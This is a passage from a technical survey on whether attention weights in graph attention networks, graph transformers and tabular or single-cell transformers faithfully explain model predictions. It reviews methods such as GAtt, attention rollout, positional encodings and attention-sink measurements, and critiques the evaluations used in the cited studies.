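Deletion identified the green nodes almost perfectly in a model without attention, while the weights of the model with unsupervised attention identified them much less accurately. That model still counted well on graphs of familiar sizes, so its high accuracy there was no evidence that its attention was right. Its errors became obvious only on larger graphs.

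However, the two rankings come from different models, and the AUC measures agreement with the correct solution, not with what each model did. If a model wrongly discards green nodes, its low weights on them accurately reflect that its later layers do not use them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a model free to attend anywhere will not necessarily choose the right nodes than that its weights are unfaithful.

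Deletion also did not always score higher than attention. On images of handwritten digits, which Knyazev and colleagues converted to graphs of up to 75 nodes, a stronger model scored 72 by deletion and 78 by unsupervised attention. But the attention score had a standard deviation of 31 across training runs, so any single run's score was unpredictable.

Most of this variation came from the random starting values. In Colors, the attention score is the product of a node's three colour features and three learned numbers, which should ideally be (0, 1, 0). In 100 runs, the outcome depended on how close the starting numbers were to this ideal, and the researchers never saw an unsupervised model recover from a bad start. They attribute this to a feedback loop. A node's output is its features times its attention weight, $Z_i = \alpha_i X_i$, so

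$$\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial w} = \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial w}$$

for the parameters $w$ that produce the features. If an important node starts with a small weight, it has little influence on training, and the rest of the model adapts to the nodes that attention has wrongly favoured. With more input features, a good start became less likely, and the AUC mostly stayed between 60 and 80.

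As a remedy, Knyazev and colleagues trained one model's attention to match the deletion scores from another model that had no attention. On Colors, the stronger model's AUC rose from 67 to 99.9. Accuracy on real data also improved slightly, for example from 75.6% to 76.2% on a protein dataset. These attention weights are more informative because they are trained to match deletion scores, which measure how the prediction changes when part of the input is removed.

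### Adding up attention along paths

A graph attention network has separate weights in every layer and head, so researchers must combine them to give each edge a single score. Those comparing explainers have usually averaged the weights. Shin and colleagues argue that averaging understates how well attention can explain a model, because it ignores where each edge sits in the computation tree.

Their example comes from a two-layer GAT trained on Infection, the task of finding a node's distance from the nearest infected node. Node 40 is a neighbour of the target, node 27. The edge between them has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer, which carries node 40's embedding directly to the target. It also has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer. That message enters node 27's own intermediate embedding, which the second layer multiplies by 0.25. The method of Shin and colleagues, GAtt, adds up the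 two routes:

$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475.$$

The average of the edge's two weights is 0.575. If another edge, from a more distant node to node 40, has a weight of 0.9 in both layers, its average is 0.9, so averaging ranks it above the direct edge. But its second-layer message can't affect the prediction for node 27, because node 27 uses node 40's output from the first layer. Only its first-layer message reaches node 27, through the direct edge's second-layer weight of 0.25, so its GAtt score is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

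In general, GAtt finds every appearance of an edge in the target's computation tree. It multiplies the attention weight there by all the weights on the remaining path to the target, then adds up the results. This has a compact matrix form. Let $A(m)$ contain the attention weights of layer $m$, with one row per receiving node. For a model with $L$ layers, the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ for target $v$ is

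$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{vj}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{ji}.$$

For the last layer, the product in the first bracket is empty, so it equals the identity matrix. The calculation involves no training or random numbers. It scored edges for 10,000 nodes up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer.

A related method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of all layers to give each input node one score. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in 2020 for transformers, where it also accounts for connections that carry an item's vector past the attention step. If the five-paper GAT used the same attention weights in two successive layers, rollout would give the following scores for paper 4.

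| Paper | Attention from paper 4 in one layer | Rollout over two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 0.237 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.174 |

Paper 1 is not a neighbour of paper 4, yet its features count as much as paper 4's own, because they arrive through paper 3. If the model only averaged features with these weights, the rollout scores would be the exact coefficients of the original features. Real layers also multiply by weight matrices and apply non-linear functions, which both rollout and GAtt leave out. The scores also stay positive, so neither method can identify evidence against a prediction.

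### How faithful the path scores are

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on seven real data sets. For each model, they chose 100 target nodes and weakened one edge at a time by setting its attention score to zero before the softmax. They then measured how well GAtt predicted the fall in the probability of the original class. The table gives the correlations for single-head models on Cora.

| Model | GAtt | Average over layers | Random scores |
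|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, two layers | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| GAT, three layers | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| GATv2, two layers | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GATv2, three layers | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The poor results of plain averaging for GAT were thus mostly due to the averaging itself. Across all seven data sets, the correlation for two-layer GATs was between 0.69 and 0.88.

The position of an edge may explain much of this success. When Shin and colleagues summed an edge's attention weights over all its appearances, without multiplying by the rest of the path, the correlation for two-layer GATs on Cora was still 0.77. Edges near the target appear more often and also tend to have larger effects. Since GAT weights on citation networks are often nearly uniform, GAtt with uniform weights might do almost as well. Comparing the two versions would separate what the attention weights contribute from what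 the graph's shape contributes.

### Why GATv2 scores less well

For two-layer GATv2 models, GAtt's correlation was only 0.05 to 0.27 across the seven data sets. The two-layer GAT and GATv2 classified 82.0% and 82.9% of Cora's test papers correctly, so accuracy does not explain their difference in correlation on that data set. GAtt could still identify which edges would change GATv2's predicted class when weakened, with an AUC of 0.96 on Cora. Its main weakness was in predicting how much the probability would change.

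GATv2's weights are harder to read than GAT's because GATv2 can rank neighbours differently for each node, so a person has to inspect each neighbourhood separately. *Concept Graph Convolutions* uses GAT's attention for this reason, as it gives one ranking for the whole graph. But a ranking that is easy to read may still not show what the prediction depends on. Shin and colleagues leave the effect of different attention designs to future work.

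Part of the gap may come from the test itself. Setting a score to zero does not always weaken an edge, since softmax depends on the differences between scores. Three neighbours with equal scores each have a weight of 0.333. If all the scores are 2, setting one to zero lowers its weight to 0.063. If all the scores are −2, the same change raises its weight to 0.787. In a GAT, LeakyReLU multiplies negative scores by 0.2, which keeps them closer to zero and limits such increases. GATv2 has no such limit on its final scores. In the five-paper example, its score for two papers with different words is already zero, so the test would record no effect.

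The test can also favour attention in a GAT, as paper 3 shows.

| Change | Effect of changing paper 1 | Effect of changing paper 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the paper from the average | 0.120 | 0.076 | 1.6 |
| Set its attention score to zero | 0.080 | 0.007 | 11 |

Setting Paper 1's score of 1.5 to zero is a large change, while setting Paper 2's score of −0.1 to zero hardly changes its weight. The test therefore disturbs edges with high attention much more than edges with low attention, so some correlation would appear even if all neighbours' messages mattered equally.

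Shin and colleagues chose this test because deleting edges can produce graphs unlike any in training. Their change has the advantage of leaving the graph intact and keeping the sum of the attention weights at 1. A high correlation shows that the output responds to the attention scores roughly as GAtt predicts, but not what the model would have predicted if the relation had been absent.

### Recovering planted explanations

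Shin and colleagues also compared GAtt with other explainers on Infection and on BA-Shapes, which has planted houses. All the models had three layers. The table gives AUCs. Random scores would get an AUC of 0.5. FastDnX explains a model by training a simpler one to imitate it.

| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.863 |
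| Average attention | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.818 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.523 | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.506 |

GAtt was the only method in the table that did well in all four cases. It matched the infection path less closely in GATv2 than in GAT, although GATv2 was the more accurate model (99.9% against 92.7%). Infection is a more convincing benchmark than BA-Shapes, where choosing edges close to the target can be enough for a good score. Shin and colleagues noticed that GAtt strongly favours these edges on BA-Shapes, even within a house.

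### Stability under changes to the graph

An explanation is of limited use if adding a few unrelated edges changes it completely. Hu, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) by adding edges and nodes around a few nodes. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products, the F1 score of a GAT fell from 0.82 to 0.24, and that of GATv2 from 0.80 to 0.37. The score of Dwivedi and Bresson's graph transformer, which applies a transformer's query-and-key attention only to each node's neighbours, fell only from 0.85 to 0.81.

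To test whether the attention weights remained informative, they removed up to half of the edges in order of attention. On the original graphs, removing the edges with the highest weights reduced accuracy much more than removing those with the lowest. This is evidence that the weights roughly track importance across a whole graph, though it does not test individual predictions. After an attack that added nodes to the graph, removing the lowest-weighted edges improved the accuracy of GAT and GATv2, so some edges with little attention were evidently lowering accuracy considerably.

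Hu and colleagues call this a complete loss of interpretability. They propose replacing the original attention with a version that meets four conditions:

- Its highest-ranked neighbours are mostly the same as in the original attention.
- Those neighbours stay the same when small changes affect the attention weights.
- Its predictions stay close to the original model's.
- Its predictions change little when the attention weights change slightly.

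They need the conditions on predictions because a ranking doesn't show how large the weights are. For example, weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) rank three neighbours in the same order but can lead to different predictions. To meet the conditions, they train the attention against the most damaging small changes they can find. With this training, the GAT's F1 score on Amazon-Photo was 0.87 before the changes to the graph and 0.86 after. Its attention weights shifted on average about a fifth as much as they did without the training.

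The method makes the model considerably more robust, but stable attention weights are not necessarily faithful to what the prediction depends on. When a GAT's accuracy collapses, its computation has changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. The first condition also ties the new attention to the ranking of the old one, so if the original ranking did not reflect what the prediction depended on, the new one can reproduce that fault more reliably.

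*Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini, 2025) found attention stable and reasonably informative in a small robotics task. The study trained a model with a GATv2 layer to recognise places in an office from the objects visible there, then removed one class of object at a time, such as all the couches. Classes whose removal shifted attention more also tended to reduce performance more when removed. Attention ranked the six classes in the same order in all three runs. In tests that kept or removed the highest-ranked objects, attention came second to integrated gradients when the selection was small, and did less well for larger selections.

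The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because Bissessur and colleagues divided both the performance loss and the attention shift by the number of objects in the class. Dividing two unrelated quantities by the same number can make them look related. The office had 35 computers, 28 chairs and 8 to 15 objects of each other class, and computers and chairs ranked last in attention. With six classes in one simulated office, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from the model and how much from these counts.

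## Graph transformers: attention between all pairs of nodes

A graph attention network can only weight the edges in its input. If one fraudster runs two accounts that share no device or internet address in the data, no attention weight connects them directly. A graph transformer lets each node attend to nodes it shares no edge with, usually to all of them. Its weights could therefore point to relations that the input graph lacks. But a model that attends to every node needs another source of information about which nodes are neighbours, and the choice of source affects what the weights mean.

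### Reach and cost

A graph transformer layer uses the queries, keys and values of ordinary attention, but its sums run over the set $V$ of all nodes:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \in V} \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i' = \text{FFN}\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \in V} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and FFN is a small network that processes each node separately. The node's old embedding $h_i$ also enters the sum directly, whatever the attention weights are. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats the attention weights as the adjacency matrix of a fully connected graph. Each weight $\alpha_{ij}$ replaces a 0 or 1, and the model recalculates it for every input.

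In the five-paper graph, paper 5's features take three GCN layers to reach paper 1 but only one transformer layer. This avoids the long chain of averages that causes over-squashing. *Attending to Graph Transformers* notes that researchers often credit graph transformers' good results, for example on molecules, to such advantages. Distant nodes can still have very little influence. If attention is uniform on the Cora citation network, each of the 2,708 papers gets a weight of 0.00037.

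The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of nodes. On Cora, each head in each layer computes 7.3 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in a GAT. On Capital One's graph of 100 million login sessions, it would compute $10^{16}$. Cuñado Barral (2025), in *Relational Deep Learning with Graph Transformers*, points out that this mostly limits Graphormer, one of the first models with global attention, to graphs of about 200 nodes.

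Some graph transformers reduce computation by attending to a sample of nodes or approximating the softmax. Some of these approximations compute the weighted sums without computing the individual attention weights. This saves memory, but anyone who wants to inspect the weight for a pair of nodes has to calculate it separately.

### What the model loses without the edges

The formula above does not include the adjacency matrix, so deleting all the edges or rewiring them at random would not change the output.

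In the five-paper graph, papers 2, 4 and 5 all contain "genetic" and not "neural", so they start with identical embeddings. Their queries are also identical, so they attend to the other papers in the same way and still have identical embeddings after the layer. No choice of weights or number of layers can separate them. But paper 2 is about neural networks and the other two are about genetic algorithms, so the model must misclassify at least one of the three. A one-layer GCN gives paper 2 a different embedding from papers 4 and 5.

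Developers therefore supply the graph in other ways, such as adding numbers to the node features, changing the attention scores, or running message passing alongside attention. Practice varies widely, according to *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice*, so a finding about the attention weights of one graph transformer may not apply to another.

### Positional encodings

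A positional encoding is a list of numbers that describes a node's place in the graph. The model adds it to the node's features or joins it to them before the first layer. One common kind comes from the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $D$ has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal (here without counting a node as its own neighbour). For any list of numbers $u$, one per node,

$$u^\top L u = \sum_{(i,j) \in E} (u_i - u_j)^2.$$

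The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues make this sum small, so they give similar numbers to neighbouring nodes. The first is constant, so it carries no information. The next few serve as coordinates, and node $i$ receives the $i$-th entry of each. Many models use a version of $L$ that corrects for differences in degree.

Another kind uses random walks. Let $M = D^{-1}A$, so that $M_{ij}$ is the probability of stepping from node $i$ to node $j$ when every neighbour is equally likely. The encoding lists the probabilities of being back at the starting node after 1, 2, up to $K$ steps:

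$$p_i = \big[M_{ii},\ (M^2)_{ii},\ \dots,\ (M^K)_{ii}\big].$$

The table shows both encodings for the five papers.

| Paper | Topic | Laplacian coordinate | Return after 2 steps | Return after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neural networks | 0.42 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 2 | neural networks | 0.42 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 3 | neural networks | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 4 | genetic algorithms | −0.34 | 0.667 | 0 |
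| 5 | genetic algorithms | −0.70 | 0.500 | 0 |

Either encoding separates paper 2 from papers 4 and 5. The Laplacian coordinate differs because paper 2 is at the other end of the graph. The three-step return probability differs because a walk can return to its starting node in three steps only by going around a triangle, and papers 1, 2 and 3 form the only triangle.

Laplacian encodings are ambiguous because reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives another valid eigenvector. With eight eigenvectors, the same graph has $2^8 = 256$ equally good encodings. Developers often flip the signs at random during training to keep the model from relying on them. Return probabilities have no such ambiguity, but they describe a node's surroundings instead of its location, so two nodes in similar surroundings can have the same encoding even if far apart. Cuñado Barral adds that Laplacian encodings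 scale poorly to large graphs, whereas the length of a random walk can be set in advance.

Positional encodings also make attention weights harder to interpret. Queries and keys then depend on both a paper's words and its position, so a large weight between two papers could reflect shared vocabulary, proximity in the graph, or both.

### Graphormer's distance bias

Graphormer puts the graph directly into the attention score:

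$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{\text{dist}(i,j)}.$$

The distance is the number of edges on the shortest path between the nodes, and training sets one number $b$ for each distance. If $b$ is much larger for a distance of 1 than for greater distances, the model behaves almost like a GAT. If $b$ is the same for every distance, distance has no effect. Graphormer also adds a learned vector to each node's features based on the node's degree, but this could not separate papers 2 and 4 in the example because both have two neighbours.

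Suppose the query-key scores are all zero and the bias is 1 for distances 0 and 1, 0 for distance 2 and −1 for distance 3. Paper 2's weights are then 0.285 for itself and for papers 1 and 3, 0.105 for paper 4 and 0.039 for paper 5. The totals for "neural" are 0.571 for papers 1 and 2, 0.458 for paper 3, 0.366 for paper 4 and 0.191 for paper 5, so a threshold of 0.4 would classify all five correctly.

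The weights in this example depend entirely on distance, so a drawing of them would show papers attending mainly to their neighbours, regardless of what the papers have in common. Because the score is a sum, an analyst can separate its two parts and check whether a large weight comes from the bias or from the query and key.

Cuñado Barral compared an adapted Graphormer without such a bias to a transformer that attends only to neighbours, using 11 prediction tasks from RelBench, a benchmark built from relational databases. The adapted Graphormer kept the degree vectors but had no distance bias, because finding shortest paths would have taken too much computation. The local model did better on all 11 tasks. On one about Formula 1 drivers, for example, its AUC was 83.0, against 76.7 for the global model. The local model also had separate parameters for different types of nodes and edges, so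 the results show only that global attention did not make up for the missing structural information, not that attention to distant nodes is useless.

### GRIT and GraphGPS

Shortest-path distance treats all neighbours alike. GRIT, another graph transformer, describes each pair of nodes in more detail with random-walk probabilities:

$$P_{ij} = \big[I_{ij},\ M_{ij},\ (M^2)_{ij},\ \dots,\ (M^{K-1})_{ij}\big].$$

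The entry $I_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same node and 0 otherwise, and the other entries give the probability of reaching $j$ from $i$ in 1, 2 or more steps. Papers 1 and 2 are neighbours, as are papers 4 and 5, and in each pair the probability of getting from the first to the second in one step is 1/2. The probability of doing so in two steps is 1/6 for papers 1 and 2, by way of paper 3, and 0 for papers 4 and 5. The pair vectors therefore show that the edge between papers 1 and 2 belongs to a triangle and the edge between papers 4 and 5 does not.

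GRIT turns these probabilities into a learned vector for each pair of nodes. Every layer uses this vector to compute the attention score and also updates it, so the attention weight in a later layer can reflect a lot of earlier computation about the pair. Storing the vectors for all $n^2$ pairs takes memory.

GraphGPS keeps message passing and runs it in parallel with global attention:

$$H' = \text{MLP}\big(\text{MPNN}(H, A) + \text{Attention}(H)\big).$$

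MPNN stands for any message-passing layer, and MLP is a small network that processes each node's combined result. The message-passing layer passes information along edges, while attention can collect it from nodes that aren't neighbors. The design is practical, but its attention weights describe only one of these two routes. An edge could determine the prediction through message passing even if the attention weight between its nodes were almost zero.

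### Three meanings of "recovering relations"

In all these models, attention can give weight to pairs of nodes that no edge connects. Yuan and colleagues describe attention as a learned, "soft" graph structure and suggest treating the input graph as prior knowledge rather than as the truth. If a model that can attend to any pair learns to give weight to the relations that matter, its attention matrix might reveal relations missing from the data.

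But "relations that matter" can mean several things, and each needs a different test.

| What attention recovers | Example in a citation network | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The input edges | The citations in the data | Compare the weights with the adjacency matrix |
| The relations the task depends on | The papers that help to predict a topic | Plant the relations in artificial data, or disturb them and measure the effect |
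| Relations true of the world | Which papers influenced which, whether or not they cite them | Compare with independent evidence |

These do not always coincide. If paper 5 borrowed its method from paper 2 without citing it, a model that attends from paper 5 to paper 2 would have found a true relation that is not an input edge. But if the words in paper 5 are enough to identify its topic, the task does not depend on this relation, and training is unlikely to produce attention that reflects it. Attention that reproduced every citation would recover the input edges but reveal nothing new.

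Even when a relation would help, the model may not learn it. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) distinguishes whether some transformer could represent a hidden graph from whether ordinary training would produce that transformer. Theoretical work on training has mostly covered trees and Markov models, which are among the simplest cases.

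### Attention Graphs

El and colleagues tested whether attention recovers the input edges. They built four models from the same transformer code, with 128 numbers per embedding, and changed only how attention worked:

- The fixed local model uses constant coefficients on the edges, like a GCN.
- The learned local model attends only to neighbours, like a GAT.
- The distance-biased model attends to all nodes but adds 1 divided by the shortest-path distance to each score, a fixed version of Graphormer's bias.
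- The free model attends to all nodes without any bias.

They trained these models on seven data sets: the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, the Wikipedia networks Chameleon and Squirrel, and the university web pages of Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. The models had one or two layers. The three with learned attention had one or two heads per layer, and the fixed local model had one.

El and colleagues averaged the heads in each layer, then combined the layers as in attention rollout into one matrix per model, which they call an Attention Graph. They justified the averaging by checking that the weights of different heads were never negatively correlated, although the correlation was weakest in the free model.

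They then kept only the largest weights, choosing a cutoff that left about as many pairs as the original graph had edges. The F1 score measures the overlap between those pairs and the true edges. If the number of pairs equals the number of edges, the score is the percentage of chosen pairs that are real edges. Choosing pairs at random would give a score close to the percentage of all pairs that have an edge, which can be calculated from the size of each data set. The table shows the models with one layer and one head, because their attention doesn't need to be combined across layers or heads.

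| Data set | Overlap by chance | Overlap, free | Overlap, distance-biased | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, distance-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.14% | 0.13% | 46.8% | 69% | 85% |
| Citeseer | 0.08% | 0.22% | 28.2% | 69% | 75% |
| Chameleon | 0.70% | 0.76% | 51.0% | 49% | 57% |
| Squirrel | 0.80% | 0.07% | 84.1% | 35% | 40% |
| Cornell | 0.89% | 0.21% | 57.4% | 69% | 65% |
| Texas | 0.97% | 0.61% | 58.4% | 75% | 77% |
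| Wisconsin | 0.82% | 1.48% | 58.1% | 81% | 80% |

Across all versions, the overlap was below 4% for free attention and between 28% and 86% for distance-biased attention. The highest overlap for free attention was 3.69%, on Texas with two layers. This is about 12 of 325 links, compared with about three expected by chance.

Scores far below chance, such as 0.07% on Squirrel, may come from the cutoff. El and colleagues searched for the cutoff in steps of 0.001, but the average attention weight in a one-layer model on Squirrel is 0.0002. The closest cutoff they tried could have kept far fewer pairs than there are edges, which would lower the F1 score.

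### What the free model received

El and colleagues conclude that a graph transformer that can learn its own structure does not tend to reproduce the input graph. But their equation for this model has no mask or distance bias, and they describe no positional encoding. As described, the model received only the words on each page or paper, so it had no information about the edges that it could have used or disregarded.

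Overlap should then be close to chance. The model could only infer edges from the features, for instance if papers that cite each other use similar words. There is a faint sign of this on Citeseer, where the overlap was above chance in all four versions. The free model there also gave non-neighbours only 0.55 to 0.84 times as much attention on average as neighbours. Part of that difference may come from papers attending to themselves, which the measure counts as local attention.

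The accuracy figures are consistent with this interpretation. On Cora, the free model classified 69% of papers correctly in all four versions, while the learned local model reached 85% with one layer and 87% with two. This gap of at least 16 points is roughly how much the citations improve these models' accuracy. The experiment shows that attention over features alone does not reconstruct the graph, and that a model without the graph is less accurate when the graph is useful. It does not test whether a transformer that receives the edges through positional encodings would attend along them.

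The high overlap of the distance-biased model is equally unsurprising. If all query-key scores were equal, a node would give each neighbour 1.65 times the weight of a node two steps away. Apart from any attention to itself, its largest weights would all go to its neighbours, so an overlap of nearly 100% would require no learning. The bias does not explain how local the attention became. It can favour neighbours over the most distant nodes by a factor of at most 2.7, yet the average weight within the neighbourhood was more than 30 times the average outside it. Strong attention from nodes to themselves probably accounts for part of this difference.

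### Reference nodes and similar accuracy

In the free model, a few nodes in every data set received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues call them reference nodes. The pattern was clearer with two layers and on larger heterophilous graphs such as Chameleon and Squirrel. The distance-biased model's attention instead concentrated on each node's own features, especially with two layers.

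On the three sets of university web pages, the two models were about equally accurate despite these differences. El and colleagues infer that the models solve the task with different algorithms. They suggest that the free model classifies a page by comparing it with the reference nodes, while the distance-biased model relies mainly on the page's own words.

That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not remove the reference nodes or otherwise test whether the predictions depend on them. Nodes can also receive a lot of attention while having little effect on the output (an attention sink). Both models also pass each page's own embedding forward regardless of attention. If a page's words are enough to classify it, the two models could be using almost the same information even though their attention matrices look completely different. A model without attention would have been a useful comparison,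 particularly because networks that ignore the edges often do well on heterophilous data.

The accuracy comparison is also imprecise. El and colleagues tested on 30% of the nodes, about 55 pages each for Cornell and Texas, so the four-point difference between the models on Cornell is a difference of roughly two pages.

A transformer that receives the edges as input can develop attention that follows the graph's structure. Shin, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, studied a model whose input lists every node and every edge as a separate item. The five-paper graph would have ten items and 100 attention weights per head. They trained the model to predict a node's degree, whether a node belongs to a ring, and the shortest-path distance between nodes. They identified the components responsible for each task by inspecting the attention, probing the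 embeddings and copying internal values from one run of the model into another. Individual heads specialised in particular tasks, and did so more sharply when the order of the nodes was shuffled during training. All three tasks depend on the input edges, so training on them pushes attention to follow those edges, whereas training to predict a web page's topic does not.

### Tables with known relations

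Testing whether attention finds relations missing from the input requires data whose true relations are known. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) created such data for tables in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*. The models they studied treat each column of a table as a node and let all columns interact. Developers often present the learned weights as a map of how the columns relate, and justify this by noting that the connected columns have related names.

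Dubbeldam and colleagues generated six data sets of ten columns each. For the three with linear relations, they drew a random graph in which each pair of columns had a 26.7% chance of an edge, then drew rows from a normal distribution that matched the graph. For the other three, they calculated columns from one another with non-linear functions, such as products and squares, and added noise.

An edge in the true graph means that two columns remain related even when all the other columns are known. In the chain $x_0 - x_1 - x_2$, for example, $x_0$ and $x_2$ are correlated but have no edge between them, because $x_0$ gives no further information about $x_2$ once $x_1$ is known.

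Each model learned to predict one randomly chosen column from the other nine, starting from a fully connected graph. For the models with attention, the researchers averaged the weights over all test rows, heads and layers. They ignored each column's attention to itself and divided each remaining weight by the largest in its row of the attention matrix, because softmax would otherwise prevent a column from having several strong relations. They used AUC to measure whether true edges had higher weights than other pairs. The table gives the results with 4,000 training rows.

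| Method | Linear data, three sets | Non-linear set 1 | Non-linear set 2 | Non-linear set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.49–0.52 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| T2G-Former | 0.51–0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| INCE | 0.48–0.54 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| FiGNN | 0.40–0.50 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BDgraph | 0.98–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

FT-Transformer is a standard transformer for tables, while T2G-Former, INCE and FiGNN learn an explicit graph between columns. BDgraph is a statistical method for estimating the graph itself, and its scores on the linear data show that the rows contained enough information to recover that graph. The four neural models averaged about 0.5, no better than chance. Training on more data, up to 100,000 rows for two of the data sets, did not help.

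Scores varied widely around the average. FT-Transformer scored 0.71 on one non-linear set, better than BDgraph, and 0.37 on another, where it gave higher weights to pairs without an edge. Its scores changed little between training runs on the same data, so its attention probably followed a consistent pattern that matched the true graph in one case but not the other. Six small graphs are too few to identify that pattern. FiGNN's scores are also hard to interpret because the model has no node for the target column. The researchers filled in zeros for the target's relations, so FiGNN could not rank any of the target's true edges highly.

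### True relations and useful ones

Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that these weights should not be used to explain how columns interact. Their test supports this if the weights are read as a description of relations in the data. It is less clear evidence on whether the weights show which relations the prediction depends on.

The reason is that edges are defined so that the other columns add nothing to the prediction once the target's neighbours in the true graph are known. In the chain above, a model can predict $x_2$ from $x_1$ alone, without using the edge between $x_0$ and $x_1$. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten columns, 36 do not involve the target. A model could predict well from the target's edges, give arbitrary weights to the other 36 pairs and still have an AUC close to 0.5. Measuring the AUC only for the nine pairs that include the target would have tested task relations more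 directly.

The researchers showed that the true graph can be useful by retraining the models with a mask that allowed interactions only along true edges. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that the model explains, on non-linear set 1.

| Method | 1,000 rows, all pairs | 1,000 rows, true edges | 4,000 rows, all pairs | 4,000 rows, true edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
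| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| FiGNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

With 1,000 rows, the mask improved T2G-Former and INCE considerably on this data set. The gains were smaller on the other sets and generally shrank as the training data grew. FiGNN benefited little, probably because it predicts from all columns combined instead of from a target node. When Dubbeldam and colleagues changed T2G-Former to predict the same way, it also gained less from the mask.

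These results are evidence that unrestricted attention does not always find the true relations when they would help. Several models would have been more accurate with the correct graph, but they did not learn it when trained only on the prediction task. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the edges between input columns. A mask that kept only the target's edges might have worked just as well, since it would also have removed most opportunities to learn false patterns from a small sample.

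Predictive accuracy also did not indicate whether attention had recovered the true edges. On non-linear set 2 with 4,000 rows, FT-Transformer explained 87% of the target's variation, but its attention ranked the true edges worse than chance.

### Attention between genes

Biologists want to know which genes regulate which others. Researchers have tried to read these regulatory networks from the attention of scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this approach with 37 analyses on four cell types.

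Attention in early layers reflected which proteins interact, and attention in late layers reflected which genes regulate others. But attention did not help predict the effects of perturbing a gene. Simple baselines that used only properties of individual genes had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88 on this task, compared with 0.70 for both attention weights and plain correlations between genes. Adding scores for pairs of genes did not improve the baselines.

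Correlation is a poor substitute for regulation because two genes can be active in the same cells when a third gene controls both. The chain of columns has the same problem, since $x_0$ and $x_2$ are correlated but have no edge between them.

Kendiukhov also disabled the attention heads associated with regulation and found no loss of performance. A summary of the work, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, reports that the heads that agreed best with known regulation were the most dispensable. Finding real regulatory relations in those heads therefore does not show that the model's predictions depend on them.

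## Which attention in a graph transformer changes the prediction

Drawings of a graph transformer's attention often show one node that almost all the others attend to. Removing the attention to that node and running the model again directly tests whether the node is as important as it looks. In experiments on molecules, the result depended heavily on how the model computed its attention scores.

### Attention sinks

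An attention sink is a node or token that receives a large share of the attention, often with little effect on the output. Sinks are common in language models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, nearly 80% of the heads concentrate on a meaningless marker at the start of the text. One explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to assign its weight somewhere even when there is no useful information to pass on.

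Another explanation is that sinks slow the mixing of embeddings and so limit over-smoothing. But *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) notes that other patterns, such as tokens attending mostly to themselves, could do the same.

Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, argue that graphs have no natural place for a sink, because no node comes first. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, measured whether sinks form anyway. A node's sink score is the average attention it receives from all $n$ nodes:

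$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} A_{uj},$$

where $A_{uj}$ is the weight that node $u$ gives to node $j$. In the five-paper example with Graphormer's distance bias, paper 3 has the highest score, 0.24, which is only slightly above the uniform share of 0.2. Bismuth counts a node as a sink in a head if its score exceeds 0.3. For a molecule of 23 atoms, that is about seven times the uniform share. To calculate the sink rate, Bismuth finds the node in each graph that is a sink in the most heads of a layer, and averages its share of the heads over all test graphs. The reported rate comes from the layer with the highest average.

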